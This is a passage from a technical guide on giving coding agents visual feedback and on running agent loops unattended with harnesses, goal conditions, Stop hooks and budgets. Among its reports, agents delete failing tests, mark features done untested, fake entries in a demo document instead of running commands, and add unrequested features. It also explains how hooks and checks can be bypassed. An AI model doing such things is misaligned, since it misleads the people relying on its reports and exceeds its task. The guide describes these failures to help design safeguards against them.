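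### Capture, compare, repair

The procedure is much the same for any program with a screen:

1. Start the program in a known state, with the same data, login and date each time (and, for a game, the same random seed). Otherwise a difference between two pictures may come from the data rather than the code.
2. Drive it to the right screen by opening the page, clicking the menu or loading the level.
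3. Wait until it has settled, with the fonts loaded, the data in place and the animations finished.
4. Capture it at fixed sizes. For the chart, these might be 320, 390 and 1280 pixels wide.
5. Load the image into the conversation and have the agent answer a specific question about it.
6. Compare it with a reference, such as the design or the last screenshot that a person approved.
7. Fix the fault and repeat from the first step at every size, because a repair for phones can break the desktop layout.

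Agents often wait for a fixed time before taking the picture. If the pause is too short, the picture shows a half-drawn page and the agent may repair a fault that doesn't exist. If it is too long, the delays add up. A two-second pause at each of three sizes takes 20 minutes over 200 rounds. *Your agent is blindfolded* (Lajili, 2026) recommends a command that waits for a named condition and gives up after a time limit. For the chart, the command could check for the lines every tenth of a second and fail after ten seconds with "Timed out waiting for the chart's lines", which is itself a useful result.

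For web pages, one tool that suits this procedure is Rodney, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built*, released in February. It keeps a Chrome browser open between commands, so an agent can open a page, click something and look at the result. A session for the chart might go like this:

```
rodney start
rodney open http://localhost:8000/chart
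rodney js 'window.innerWidth'
rodney click '#line-3'
rodney js 'document.querySelector("#label-3").textContent'
rodney screenshot /tmp/chart.png
rodney stop
```

The `js` command runs a line of JavaScript in the page and prints the result. Here the agent uses it to check which width it is viewing and whether tapping the third line opened the right label, so the session returns text as well as a picture.

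Willison designed Rodney's help text to contain everything an agent needs, which keeps the prompt short. In a note from the same month, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to read the help text, try out some new pages and a menu, and check that the screenshots looked OK. Claude opened the site, clicked the menu, waited half a second and saved a screenshot. It opened the image file, reported that the menu now had only "Debug" and "Log out", and moved on to the remaining tests. Claude's desktop app also displays each image the agent opens, so a person can see what it looked at.

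Desktop programs are harder to reach because most have no address for a browser tool to open. Electron apps are an exception. Electron is a framework that runs a program's interface inside Chromium, the browser underlying Chrome. Juri Strumpflohner, who works at the software company Nx, explains the set-up in *A Visual Feedback Loop for Electron Apps with Claude Code*. The developer starts the app with one extra option, `--remote-debugging-port=9333`, and the agent controls it through a tool called agent-browser:

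```
agent-browser connect 9333
agent-browser tab
agent-browser screenshot /tmp/app.png
agent-browser snapshot -i
```

After connecting, these commands list the app's windows, save a screenshot and return the page's structure as text. Chrome often uses port 9222, so Strumpflohner advises picking a free port. An agent connected to the wrong program could still take clear screenshots of it, so it is worth listing the windows first.

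The example app displays "tRPC IPC test: pong". An Electron app has one process that deals with the operating system and another that draws the window. The word "pong" appears only if a message has gone from one process to the other and back, so one screenshot tests both the drawing and the connection.

Strumpflohner leaves the debugging option on throughout development and sees no downside. The released version shouldn't include the option, because other programs on the same computer can control the app through the debugging port.

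### What a model overlooks in a picture

Once the image is in the context window, its usefulness depends on how well the model reads it. In August, Willison (2026) had Claude Fable 5 build a game about raccoons from a single prompt. Claude took screenshots at desktop and phone widths, noticed that the raccoon was invisible on a phone and fixed the problem. It also generated a picture for the title screen and called it "gorgeous". But on a desktop, the page showed only the top third of the picture, which had no raccoon in it. Claude had apparently judged the image file rather than the page that displayed it.

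*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 58% of the questions included an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Making an agent reason more is therefore a poor way to fix misread screenshots.

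Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time (0.97^16), so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. A second look at the same screenshot will therefore catch fewer errors than it would if mistakes were independent, and it is better to give the agent a different kind of evidence.

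The exam probably exaggerates how often agents misread ordinary screenshots, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and didn't allow tools. Individual people also got only 90.8% of the original questions right. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) found the same weakness with 2,876 other questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, as an agent does when it approves a raccoon with a giant eyeball over its head.

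If the harness shrinks a screenshot of a long page from 6,000 pixels tall to 1,500, text that was 12 pixels high becomes 3 pixels high, and no model can read it. The agent can easily prevent this by cropping the part it needs to read, such as a legend, from the full-size screenshot and viewing the crop instead.

### What else the program can return

A screenshot is only one way to find out what a program displayed. The others have different blind spots:

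| What comes back | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anything visible, including faults nobody predicted | Motion, anything behind a click, and details the model overlooks |
| Pixel difference from an approved picture | Changes too subtle for the model to notice | Whether a change is an improvement, and faults in the approved picture |
| Element positions | Overlaps and gaps, to the pixel | Cut-off text, poor colours, and shapes inside a canvas |
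| Accessibility tree | The names and roles of buttons, headings and labels | Most of their appearance |
| Console errors | Crashes and files that failed to load | Anything that goes wrong without an error |
| Video | Motion, order and timing | Anything that happens between the frames the model receives |
| Program state | Exact values, such as a score or the selected line | Whether the screen displays those values correctly |

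The accessibility tree is the outline of a page that a browser provides to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A canvas is a surface that a program paints on directly. The browser tracks the outer rectangle of a canvas but not the shapes inside it, so code that draws a chart on a canvas has to report the positions of the shapes itself.

The tolerance for pixel differences needs some care. A phone screenshot of 390 by 844 pixels has 329,160 pixels. If a legend entry of 60 by 12 pixels disappears, at most 720 pixels change, or 0.2%. A tolerance of 1%, which a team might choose because fonts look slightly different on different computers, would miss that change. It might also reject a harmless edit that moved the whole page down by one pixel. Comparing only the legend works better, because the same 720 pixels make up 8.6% of a 140 by 60 pixel region.

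*Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* describes how Willison extended the shot-scraper tool to record browser sessions. Models usually receive sampled frames rather than the whole video. At f frames per second, a glitch lasting d seconds appears in at least one sampled frame with probability d × f, capped at 1. At two frames per second, a 0.1-second flicker has a 20% chance of appearing in the sample.

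Meiklejohn's dead cards showed that a page can look right without working. A page can also look right but contain the wrong chart data, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond NL2Code*. For the chart, a sensible minimum would be screenshots at three widths, the element positions, the console errors and the numbers plotted in each line.

### Adding measurement to the model's own looking

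Two systems published in November combine pictures with exact measurement. *LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent copy a web page from a screenshot. The harness first turns the screenshot into a written description of the page. Measuring tools supply the text, positions and colours, and the model decides which elements belong together. After each attempt, the harness extracts the same kind of description from the browser, matches up the elements and lists the differences, such as a heading that is 24 pixels high and should be 32. It also gives the agent each element's location in the code.

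Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 one round of repairs on the same faulty pages with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Differences repaired | New defects per page | Change in likeness (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 34.0% | 14.6 | +0.4 |
| Raw measurements | 41.2% | 13.7 | −1.4 |
| Both descriptions | 11.8% | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Both descriptions and the list of differences | 46.3% | 4.9 | +0.7 |
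| The same, with code locations | 53.8% | 5.1 | +1.9 |

With screenshots, the agent repaired a third of the differences but damaged about fifteen other elements on each page. With the list of differences, it made more repairs and did a third as much damage. The two descriptions were nearly useless without that list, presumably because the model had to find the differences itself. A harness should therefore compute the differences before showing the agent the numbers. The first two columns are biased towards LiveWorkspace because they use its own descriptions to count faults, but the last column comes from a separate evaluation and supports the same conclusion.

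The gain for the whole system was smaller. LiveWorkspace scored 93.6 for likeness on one benchmark and 83.2 on another, compared with 91.8 and 81.2 for a version of GPT-5.2 that made as many calls and used screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, scored 93.2 and 83.4 without the harness. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the harness with Opus 4.8, and it may add less to a better model.

In their 100 artificial editing tests, the agent had to change one of several similar elements, given its position on the screen, but the code listed the elements in a different order. The agent succeeded 93% of the time with LiveWorkspace and 41% without it. Xiao and colleagues also found that the reference should stay fixed. The final score was about 92.2 when the harness kept the original target description and 91.2 when it rebuilt the description before each of five rounds. Keeping the original also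 used 42.7% fewer input tokens. Likewise, an unattended agent should not be allowed to replace the picture it has to match.

LiveWorkspace depends on measurements from a browser, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test clicking or different screen widths. *VibeVideoAgent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers motion and sound when an agent writes a program to produce a video. The program can finish without an error even if labels in the video overlap or the narration runs two seconds behind the picture.

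In VibeVideoAgent, a second model watches short excerpts in a separate conversation and sends the coding agent brief findings with times and positions. This keeps thousands of frames out of the coding agent's context window. Ordinary software measures what a model can't judge reliably, including loudness, silences of a quarter of a second or more, frozen frames and damage to the file. If a requirement concerns both sound and picture but the finding cites only one, the harness sets the verdict to "uncertain". If the agent claims a repair but the new video file is identical to the old one, the harness sets the verdict to "unchanged", which catches cases where the agent edited the code but didn't run it.

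On 239 tasks, the average quality rating (from 1 to 5) rose from 4.03 to 4.43 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 4.03 to 4.27 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.97 to 4.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The largest gains were in sound and its timing. The model that watched the excerpts was also one of the two judges, which probably inflated the ratings. However, the other judge's average rating for Opus also rose, from 3.91 to 4.25.

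With better feedback, Sonnet met fewer of the detailed requirements, 94.6% instead of 96.4%, because it often rewrote a whole script to fix one fault and lost details that had been right. In a smaller test with Opus on 36 tasks, removing the measuring tools lowered the quality rating only from 4.40 to 4.33, but it lowered compliance with the technical requirements from 98.4% to 95.8%. So having a second model view the output seems to account for most of the improvement in quality, and the measurements mainly keep the file playable and within its specification.

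### Tools made for one application

General browser tools can't reach everything a developer wants an agent to see. Lajili works at Poolside, which makes AI models and coding agents, and its product runs inside a code editor rather than on a web page. He built a command-line tool, Spoolside, that gives agents access to the product. Spoolside takes screenshots, collects logs from the different parts of the system and restarts those parts when necessary. It also has commands for whole actions, such as sending a message and waiting for the reply.

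Lajili wants the agent to reproduce a bug before it edits anything. An agent that can't reach the faulty screen and recognise the fault can't tell whether its repair worked, so a person has to check. When a button is too far to the left, for example, he asks what the agent would have needed to notice the problem itself, rather than telling it to move the button. Giving the agent the ability to notice such problems takes longer than moving one button, but it helps with every later layout fault.

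Lajili suggests finding missing commands by having a model look for repeated actions in the agent's past logs. Frequent pauses, for example, suggest that the agent lacks a proper waiting command. An application with many kinds of user may need an easy way to log in as each of them.

He offers no measurements, and Poolside hasn't published Spoolside. He also prefers temporary checks to permanent tests, which he finds rigid and hard to maintain. Temporary checks work when someone is there to start the next exploration, but permanent tests like Centaur's are safer in an overnight run.

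### Output that no screenshot captures

Many faults in games don't appear in any single picture. In the raccoon game, Claude added a guard dog that picks up the player's scent within 12 units and gives up if the player gets 17 units away. Willison reports that Claude checked this with an automated test in which the dog wandered, followed the player and caught them. The test didn't need a picture because the program can output the dog's position and current action.

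This is easier when the game's rules run separately from its graphics and always give the same result for the same inputs. tgvashworth's *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude* describes a game of fighting robots built this way. Claude could test the physics without drawing anything, and the project has 647 tests, some with generated inputs. For a 3D game, Lajili suggests a map of the world made of text characters, which an agent can read directly.

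Logged values can even capture some of what players call game feel. Suppose a character runs at speed s and jumps with upward speed v under gravity g. It lands at the height it started from after 2v/g seconds, so the jump covers

distance = 2sv / g

With a running speed of 5 metres per second, an upward speed of 4 and gravity of 10, the jump covers 4 metres. A script with perfect timing can just cross a 4-metre gap, but a person would find it very frustrating. If the gap is 3.2 metres, the player can jump up to 0.8 metres early, which gives a window of 0.16 seconds to press the button. A test could require that margin for every gap in the level.

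Matches between computer players can test whether a game is fair. Willison had Claude add a four-player map to Battle Drones, a strategy game, with computer players filling any empty places. The map looks the same from all four corners, so equally skilled players should each win about a quarter of the matches. In 400 matches, each should win 100, give or take about 9. If the player in one corner won 140, the map or the code would have a fault that no screenshot would show.

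Willison was somewhat embarrassed to find that telling Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun" worked, but a person had to play the game to judge whether it was more fun. Spawn, an online game that players change by typing requests, relies on its players for this judgement. Its founder, Jacob Sansbury, says that agents read every error and bug report and release changes hourly. About 60% of the agents' work starts from an error, a bug report, a feature request or something odd in the logs. Willison thinks this works surprisingly well for a game but has trouble imagining it for software where mistakes matter more. It also requires a lot of players, which a new project doesn't have.

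Sound is similar. An agent can measure loudness and silence, and it can work on music as text. Willison asked Claude to design a simple written format for music before composing anything, and Claude produced six tracks that a browser can play. A program could check such a score for wrong notes or bars of the wrong length. But Willison, not Claude, listened to the tracks and found them surprisingly good.

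Some graphics faults depend on the hardware. Agents often run on cloud computers without a graphics processor, where the browser draws 3D scenes in software. A screenshot taken there may look right even if the game stutters on a phone. The game can log how long each frame takes, but somebody has to run it on a real phone for those times to be meaningful.

For a physical device, a simulator runs the program against a model of the hardware. It can show that the program switches a motor on at the right moment, but the simulated motor will never stall unless the model includes the load. A current sensor on the real motor can detect a stall, because a stalled motor draws much more current than one that is turning.

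A person needs to check whatever remains at planned moments. The most valuable check is usually early, when the first version runs and little else depends on it. For the raccoon game, Willison told Claude to save and upload its work as often as possible, and a hosting service published each version within about 30 seconds. Willison could then try the game on a phone while the agent kept working. For checks at the end, Willison made Showboat, a tool that agents use to assemble a document of commands, their results and screenshots. Agents have sometimes edited that document directly instead of running the commands, so it can guide what a person tries but doesn't prove that the software works.

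### A legend that fits but can't be read

Suppose that after a night's work the chart's legend passes the rectangle test at all 961 widths. To make it fit on the narrowest phones, the agent shrank the legend's box and told the browser to hide any text that overflowed. The legend entries for Northern Ireland and Northern Italy now both read "Northern I".

The rectangles don't overlap, the console has no errors and the accessibility tree contains both full names. Only the screenshot shows that legend text is cut off, and a model asked whether the legend fits may well answer yes. It is better to have the model copy each entry exactly as it appears in an enlarged crop, so that a script can compare the result with the names in the data. This should happen in a fresh conversation, because an agent that already has the names in its context may fill in the missing letters.

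Once someone has found this fault, it doesn't take a picture to find it again. A browser can report how wide a box is and how much width its contents need:

```js
if (entry.scrollWidth > entry.clientWidth)
  throw new Error(`"${entry.textContent}" needs ${entry.scrollWidth} px ` +
                  `but has only ${entry.clientWidth} px.`);
```

The screenshot also shows an entry that is hard to read because it is golden yellow on white. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for making pages readable, define contrast as

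contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The luminance of this yellow (#FFC107) is about 0.594, so its contrast with white is 1.05 / 0.644, or 1.63. The guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text.

The agent can calculate this quickly, but it can't fix the problem without breaking a requirement, because each entry must be the same colour as its line. Dark text next to a coloured square would solve the problem if the developer allowed it. If the specification doesn't state which requirement takes priority, the agent may darken the line on the chart instead, and the new colour could be hard to distinguish from that of the line beside it.

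## Setting up a loop that runs unattended

An agent that can't make a legend both readable and the right colour would normally ask somebody. If nobody is there to answer, it will probably choose one, write a closing message and stop, even if other tasks remain. An unattended run therefore needs something outside the agent to restart it, give it the remaining tasks and eventually stop it.

### The Ralph loop

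The simplest version is one line of shell script. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published it in July 2025 and called it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, gives the original command:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

PROMPT.md is a file of instructions, and Amp is a coding agent. The command sends the file to Amp, waits for Amp to finish, and repeats until someone stops it. Each session starts with an empty context window, so only progress saved in files carries over.

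*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a fuller version. The script picks the next unfinished task from a list, adds any saved notes and calls the agent. It then runs the tests, records the outcome in a progress file and marks the task as done, failed or blocked. Git, which most developers use to record versions of their code, keeps the history, so a later session can look up or undo an earlier change.

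Starting each session fresh clears earlier failed attempts out of the context window and keeps the session to one job. According to *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, Huntley objects to long sessions because a summarised conversation can contain two or three goals, some already finished, and the model loses track of which ones are finished.

Short sessions also process less text, because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn. If a session starts with s tokens of instructions and each turn adds a tokens, then k turns split evenly over m sessions process

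tokens = k·s + a·k·(k/m − 1)/2

Suppose the specification and notes take 40,000 tokens, each turn adds 2,000, and the job takes 200 turns. One long session would process about 48 million tokens, while ten sessions of 20 turns each would process about 12 million. The cost falls by a smaller proportion, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and each new session has to reread some files. Summarising a long conversation also reduces the number of tokens processed.

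Ralph can't distinguish good work from bad. If one session puts the legend over the data, the next may well treat the placement as intentional. The loop depends on its checks to catch such errors and on a person to end it. Huntley used "overbaking" for what happens when a loop runs too long. In one case, the agent added support for post-quantum cryptography, which nobody had asked for.

Dex, of HumanLayer, had mixed results. For a personal productivity tool, Dex wrote half a page of ideas, used one loop to turn them into specifications and another to build the program, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The program was bad, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex wanted. Dex also ran a loop for six hours that brought a messy web project into line with a written standard. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but other people had changed the same files in the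 meantime, and the team never merged it. Dex now runs such a loop once a night and merges one small change each morning.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* added more structure to the same idea. A set-up agent, called the initializer, runs once to turn a short request into a list of features, write a script that starts the program, and create a progress file and a Git history. A coding agent then runs in repeated sessions, completing one feature in each. The two agents have different prompts but can use the same model, as JR Academy points out.

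For a copy of a chat website, the list ran to more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it. An entry for the chart might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "The legend stays on the page and off the data at every width",
  "steps": [
    "Run the legend check from 320 to 1280 pixels",
    "Open the page at 390 pixels and read every legend entry",
    "Tap the third line and confirm that its label opens"
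  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every feature starts out marked as failing, and the coding agent may change only the last field. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer (2026). The prompt included the instruction that it was "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", because agents sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

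Each part of the harness was meant to stop a particular failure. Fode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, and JR Academy describe them as follows:

| What went wrong | What the harness does about it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway | One feature per session |
| A later session saw working code and declared the whole project finished | A list in which every feature starts as failing |
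| Each session spent time working out what had already happened | A progress file, the Git history and a start-up script |
| The agent marked features as finished without trying them | End-to-end tests in a browser |
| New code hid a fault that was already there | A quick test of the program at the start of each session |

If the agent sets `passes`, the value is only as reliable as the agent. In an overnight run, it is safer for a script outside the agent to run the check and update `passes`.

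### What newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic built the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit. Anthropic called this "context anxiety" and found that summarising the conversation didn't stop it, so the harness cleared the context window and started a new session from a written handoff. The behaviour disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight". A later harness ran as one continuous session and summarised older material when necessary.

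With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the rule of one feature at a time, because the model could keep a larger build in order without it. In the first attempt to simplify the harness, the engineer had removed so much at once that the results got worse and nobody could tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then went back and removed one part at a time. Anyone with an old harness can simplify it this way, keeping the task and the checks fixed.

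Dex disagrees about resets. When Anthropic released a Ralph plugin in December 2025 that kept a single session going, Dex objected that the point of Ralph is to give each small piece of work its own context window. Neither side published a controlled comparison. Anthropic was judging a few large builds with its own models, and today's models are newer. Starting with a continuous session seems reasonable for one connected job. Separate sessions still make sense for a list of unrelated jobs, since the details of one don't help with the next.

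The progress file and Git history are worth keeping in both cases, because sessions crash. Anthropic's hosted service originally kept the conversation log, the harness and the agent's workspace in the same container (an isolated environment for running programs), so the session was lost if the container failed. The log is now stored outside the container, so a new harness can read it and continue from the last recorded event. Someone running an agent at home can get most of this benefit by having the agent commit each finished piece of work to Git and saving the log in a folder the agent can't edit.

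### How firmly a check holds Claude Code

Anthropic describes four ways to stop Claude Code from finishing before a check passes:

| Method | Who decides whether the work is finished | What the decision is based on |
|---|---|---|
| A request in the prompt | The agent doing the work | Whatever the agent has looked at |
| A `/goal` condition | A small, fast model | The conversation so far |
| A Stop hook | A script | The result of running the check |
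| A second agent | A reviewer with a fresh context | The changes and the criteria it receives |

A one-sentence request, such as "run the legend check and keep going until it passes", is often enough when someone is nearby, but the agent can still decide that a failure doesn't matter.

The `/goal` command arrived in May, in a version that Inventive HQ dates to the 11th. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the developer types a condition of up to 4,000 characters and Claude starts work. After each turn (everything the agent does before it hands back control), a second model reads the condition and the conversation, judges the condition met, not yet met or impossible, and gives a reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance.

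The second model can't run commands or open files, so the condition should name output that Claude has to print:

```text
/goal "npm run check:legend" prints "961 widths passed" and exits 0,
and "git status" shows no changes in the checks folder,
or stop after 20 turns
```

A condition such as "the legend looks good on a phone" would give the evaluator little to judge by except the agent's opinion. Osmani (2026) stresses in *Practical Loop Engineering* that this evaluator only tests whether the conversation meets the stated rules, not whether the work is good.

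The "impossible" answer could help with the yellow legend entry, whose requirements conflict. If the evaluator detects the conflict, Claude Code clears the goal and records the reason. It also clears the goal when the account runs out of credit or its login fails, but keeps it through temporary problems such as rate limits. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code returns control to the user with the goal still set.

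The 20-turn limit is fairly soft because Claude reports its progress against it and the evaluator judges that progress from the conversation, so a firm limit has to be enforced outside the conversation.

A Stop hook is a command that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to stop. For the chart, it could be this script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if output=$(npm run check:legend 2>&1); then
  exit 0                    # the check passed, so Claude may stop
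fi
echo "$output" >&2          # Claude receives this text
exit 2                      # and has to continue
```

This is the firmest of the four, but it can be overridden. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, Claude Code overrides the hook after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row with no tool call in between. A setting raises that number. An agent that makes a useless edit after each block never reaches the cap, so the cap won't limit spending.

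Anthropic also suggests a few lines that let Claude stop if the hook has already made it continue once. They prevent endless loops, but if a developer copies them into the script above, Claude can stop after one retry even if the check still fails.

A hook in a project's settings file applies to every session in that project, including one where someone only wants to ask a question. Dex complained that Anthropic's plugin left such a hook behind and that deleting the plugin's state file broke Claude Code in that folder. The agent may also be able to edit the check. Another hook can block the agent's editing tool from changing certain files, but the agent could still change them with a shell command, so the check should be in a folder that the operating system won't let the agent write to.

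In the last method, a second agent examines the result. Setting up a useful reviewer takes some work, which the next section covers.

### Goals in Codex

OpenAI added a `/goal` command to the command-line version of Codex on 30 April. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. At the end of each turn, Codex inserts a prompt to continue, or a different prompt if the token budget has run out. The command left its experimental phase on 21 May (gihyo.jp, 2026) and also works in the Codex app and code-editor extension.

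Codex and Claude Code differ in who decides that the work is finished. In Codex, the model doing the work marks its own goal as complete, according to erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation*. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists "achieved" as a state the agent assesses for itself, "unmet" for a goal that something external blocks, and "budget_limited" for a goal that has run out of tokens. The token budget has an advantage over a turn limit written into the condition because the software counts the tokens.

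OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends one objective with one stopping condition, commands that prove progress, and a short progress log. It describes a goal as a background task that the user doesn't need to monitor. That is optimistic for visual work, because the same model writes the code and decides when it is finished. Codex has Stop hooks too, and an example in the code change *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* blocks the agent from stopping and gives it a reason to continue, so a developer can run the same legend check in either product.

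### Loop engineering and what it costs

By June, developers were calling this work loop engineering. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as designing the system that prompts the agent, instead of prompting the agent directly. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had similarly said, "My job is to write loops."

Osmani's loop has five parts. A schedule starts the work, separate copies of the project keep agents from overwriting one another, written instructions supply what they need to know, connections let them use other services, and a second agent checks the first. A file or task board outside the conversation records what is done. In his example, a morning run reads the previous day's test failures and new bug reports, has one agent draft each fix and another review it, and leaves anything it can't handle for him.

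Osmani describes himself as sceptical, and his first worry is cost. Advice about loops often comes from people with as many tokens as they want, and each extra agent uses more. In *Long-running Agents*, he warns that an agent without a hard cap can spend a week's budget in an afternoon.

The published prices are old but give a sense of scale. Huntley put the cost of running Sonnet 4.5 in a loop at $10.42 an hour, according to LinearB. Another LinearB article describes a night in 2025 when six servers ran for six to eight hours, cost about $600 and produced copies of several products that were roughly 90% finished. The article gives the rate as $10 to $12 an hour, although $600 over 36 to 48 server-hours is $12.50 to $16.70. Neither price includes the time someone spent reviewing the code or finishing the remaining 10%.

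Osmani also nearly published changes after reading an agent's research but only skimming its code. He had asked the agent to study competing products and draft whatever his own project lacked. He later realised that the changes would have made the project more complicated for little benefit.

In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher reports good results from using loops to translate a program into another language, try out ways to make code faster, look for security holes and do research. Most of these jobs either transform existing code or produce something nobody intends to keep. He has had little success with code he wants to maintain. A new chart is closer to code that will be maintained, so its first unattended run should be short.

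### A first run

1. **Isolate the workspace.** Willison's favourite option is a rented cloud machine, where a rogue agent can damage only what is on it. A container on one's own computer is also a reasonable choice. A Git worktree, which is a second working folder with its own branch of the same project, keeps agents from overwriting each other's files but doesn't protect the rest of the computer. Agents in separate worktrees also need separate web addresses, or one may take screenshots of the other's page.

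2. **Limit permissions.** Allow the commands the job needs and block internet access except to trusted sites. Claude Code's auto mode has another model review each command and block risky ones, but in a non-interactive run repeated blocks don't end the run, so the log needs checking for them. Give the agent logins only for test systems. For a test on the hosting service Fly.io, Willison created a separate organisation with a $5 limit and an access key that worked nowhere else.

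3. **Set a budget.** Use a spending limit at the provider, a time limit for each session and a maximum number of sessions. An instruction in the prompt isn't a budget, because the agent can lose track of it.

4. **Write the stopping rules.** Cover success, lack of progress and questions that only a person can answer. Osmani's example of a performance goal requires every turn to improve at least one measurement, and ends the run after two turns without improvement or ten turns in all. For the yellow legend entry, the rule might be to write the question in the progress file, leave the colour alone and go on to the next task.

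5. **Run the checks before the agent starts.** At least one should fail. If they all pass, they don't test the new work.

6. **Try a small piece.** For a migration of 2,000 files, Anthropic suggests refining the prompt on the first two or three. For the chart, one feature is enough. It is also worth giving the loop a check that can't pass, to see whether it really stops.

7. **Read the log, look at the page, then lengthen the run.** Go from half an hour to two hours, and then to a night, but only if the last run stopped for the right reason.

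This script covers most of the limits for a trial on Linux, with the permissions in the project's settings file:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# The checks and logs are outside the agent's workspace.
last=$(../checks/all.sh) && { echo "The checks already pass."; exit 1; }

for i in 1 2 3 4 5; do
  timeout 30m claude -p "$(cat PROMPT.md)" \
    --output-format stream-json --verbose > "../logs/session-$i.jsonl"

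  if result=$(../checks/all.sh); then
    echo "All checks passed after session $i."; exit 0
  fi
  echo "$result" > "../logs/checks-$i.txt"

  if [ "$result" = "$last" ]; then
    echo "Session $i made no difference to the checks."; exit 1
  fi
  last="$result"
done
echo "Five sessions used, and the checks still fail."; exit 1
```

The agent can work for at most two and a half hours, which would cost about $26 at Huntley's old rate. Without the output option, Claude Code prints nothing until a session ends. The checks must print the same text when nothing has changed, so they should leave out times and dates.

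For larger runs, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) suggests using cheaper models for routine tasks and ordinary scripts for anything that doesn't need judgment. It also recommends testing on part of the work first, because some of Claude Code's workflows can start hundreds of agents.

### Nine hours and 71 issues

h0bb3, in *Ralph Wiggum Loops*, reports on an overnight run from January with unusually complete figures. Three Claude Code agents worked on a role-playing game for about nine hours. Each agent took the most urgent issue (a written task or bug report) from a shared list and labelled it so that the others would leave it alone. It wrote a test and the code, merged the result into the main version, deployed it and exited. A shell loop then started a new session.

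| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues completed | 71 |
| Merge conflicts | 25 |
| Claude Code crashes | 2 |
| Stuck shells | 3 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents have changed the same lines. An agent that hit one threw away its work and returned the issue to the list, and a later session tried again from the latest code. Conflicts ended 25 of the 96 attempts (26%), but none needed a person.

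h0bb3 had prepared carefully. The agents worked from a design document of more than 50 pages, which h0bb3 had developed by having Claude ask questions about the game. The instructions also contained rules learned from earlier crashes. Agents kept deleting the folder that their own shell was working in, and telling them to leave it first removed about 90% of the crashes.

The figures show that the loop kept running and that the agents could share a project. They are much weaker evidence about the game, because agents wrote the tests, judged the results and closed the issues. At the end of the post, h0bb3 still had 71 features to review. Spending ten minutes on each would take almost 12 hours, longer than the run.

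The count of 71 is also hard to interpret. Agents could create issues as well as close them, and one audit produced six new ones. According to h0bb3, each of the 37 increases in the game's version number marked a completed feature or fix, so many of the 71 issues must have been smaller. The post omits the cost and the number of features that worked when somebody played the game. The agents also ran with all permission checks switched off and deployed their own work, which is a bad example for a first run.

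### Signs of trouble in the log

The log of a night's work is too long to read from start to finish. The results of the checks after each session are a better place to begin. Suppose the chart's look like this:

```text
session 1   At 390 px the legend runs 22 px off the page.
session 2   At 390 px the legend covers 14 × 60 px of the data.
session 3   At 390 px the legend runs 22 px off the page.
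```

The agent is swapping one fault for another, as in the Blender experiment where the trees kept disappearing. The script above wouldn't detect this, because it compares each result only with the previous one. For a longer run, it should compare each result with all earlier ones and stop when a result repeats.

Repeated edits to one file often go with this pattern. Git can list the files that changed in the most commits overnight:

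```bash
git log --since="12 hours ago" --name-only --pretty=format: \
  | grep . | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

A high count can be harmless, since every new feature may add a line to the same settings file. But if the edits keep changing the same few lines, that is a bad sign, and more sessions probably won't help. The agent may need a value it can't see, such as the rectangle the browser has calculated, or the requirements may conflict.

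Reruns are easier to spot. Osmani's rule is that it is probably time to stop when the agent runs the same command a third time and the result hasn't changed since the second. An agent that reruns a test without editing anything may be retrying an unreliable test until it passes, or waiting for a server that has crashed, which a person can confirm by checking the server's log.

Growing scope shows up in the list of changed files. An agent working on a chart legend has no obvious reason to change the login page or install a new library. Scope may also be growing if the progress file has more open tasks in the morning than the night before. Agents find real problems as they work, so it is better to let them write suggestions in a separate file than to forbid suggestions. A person can then decide which ones become tasks.

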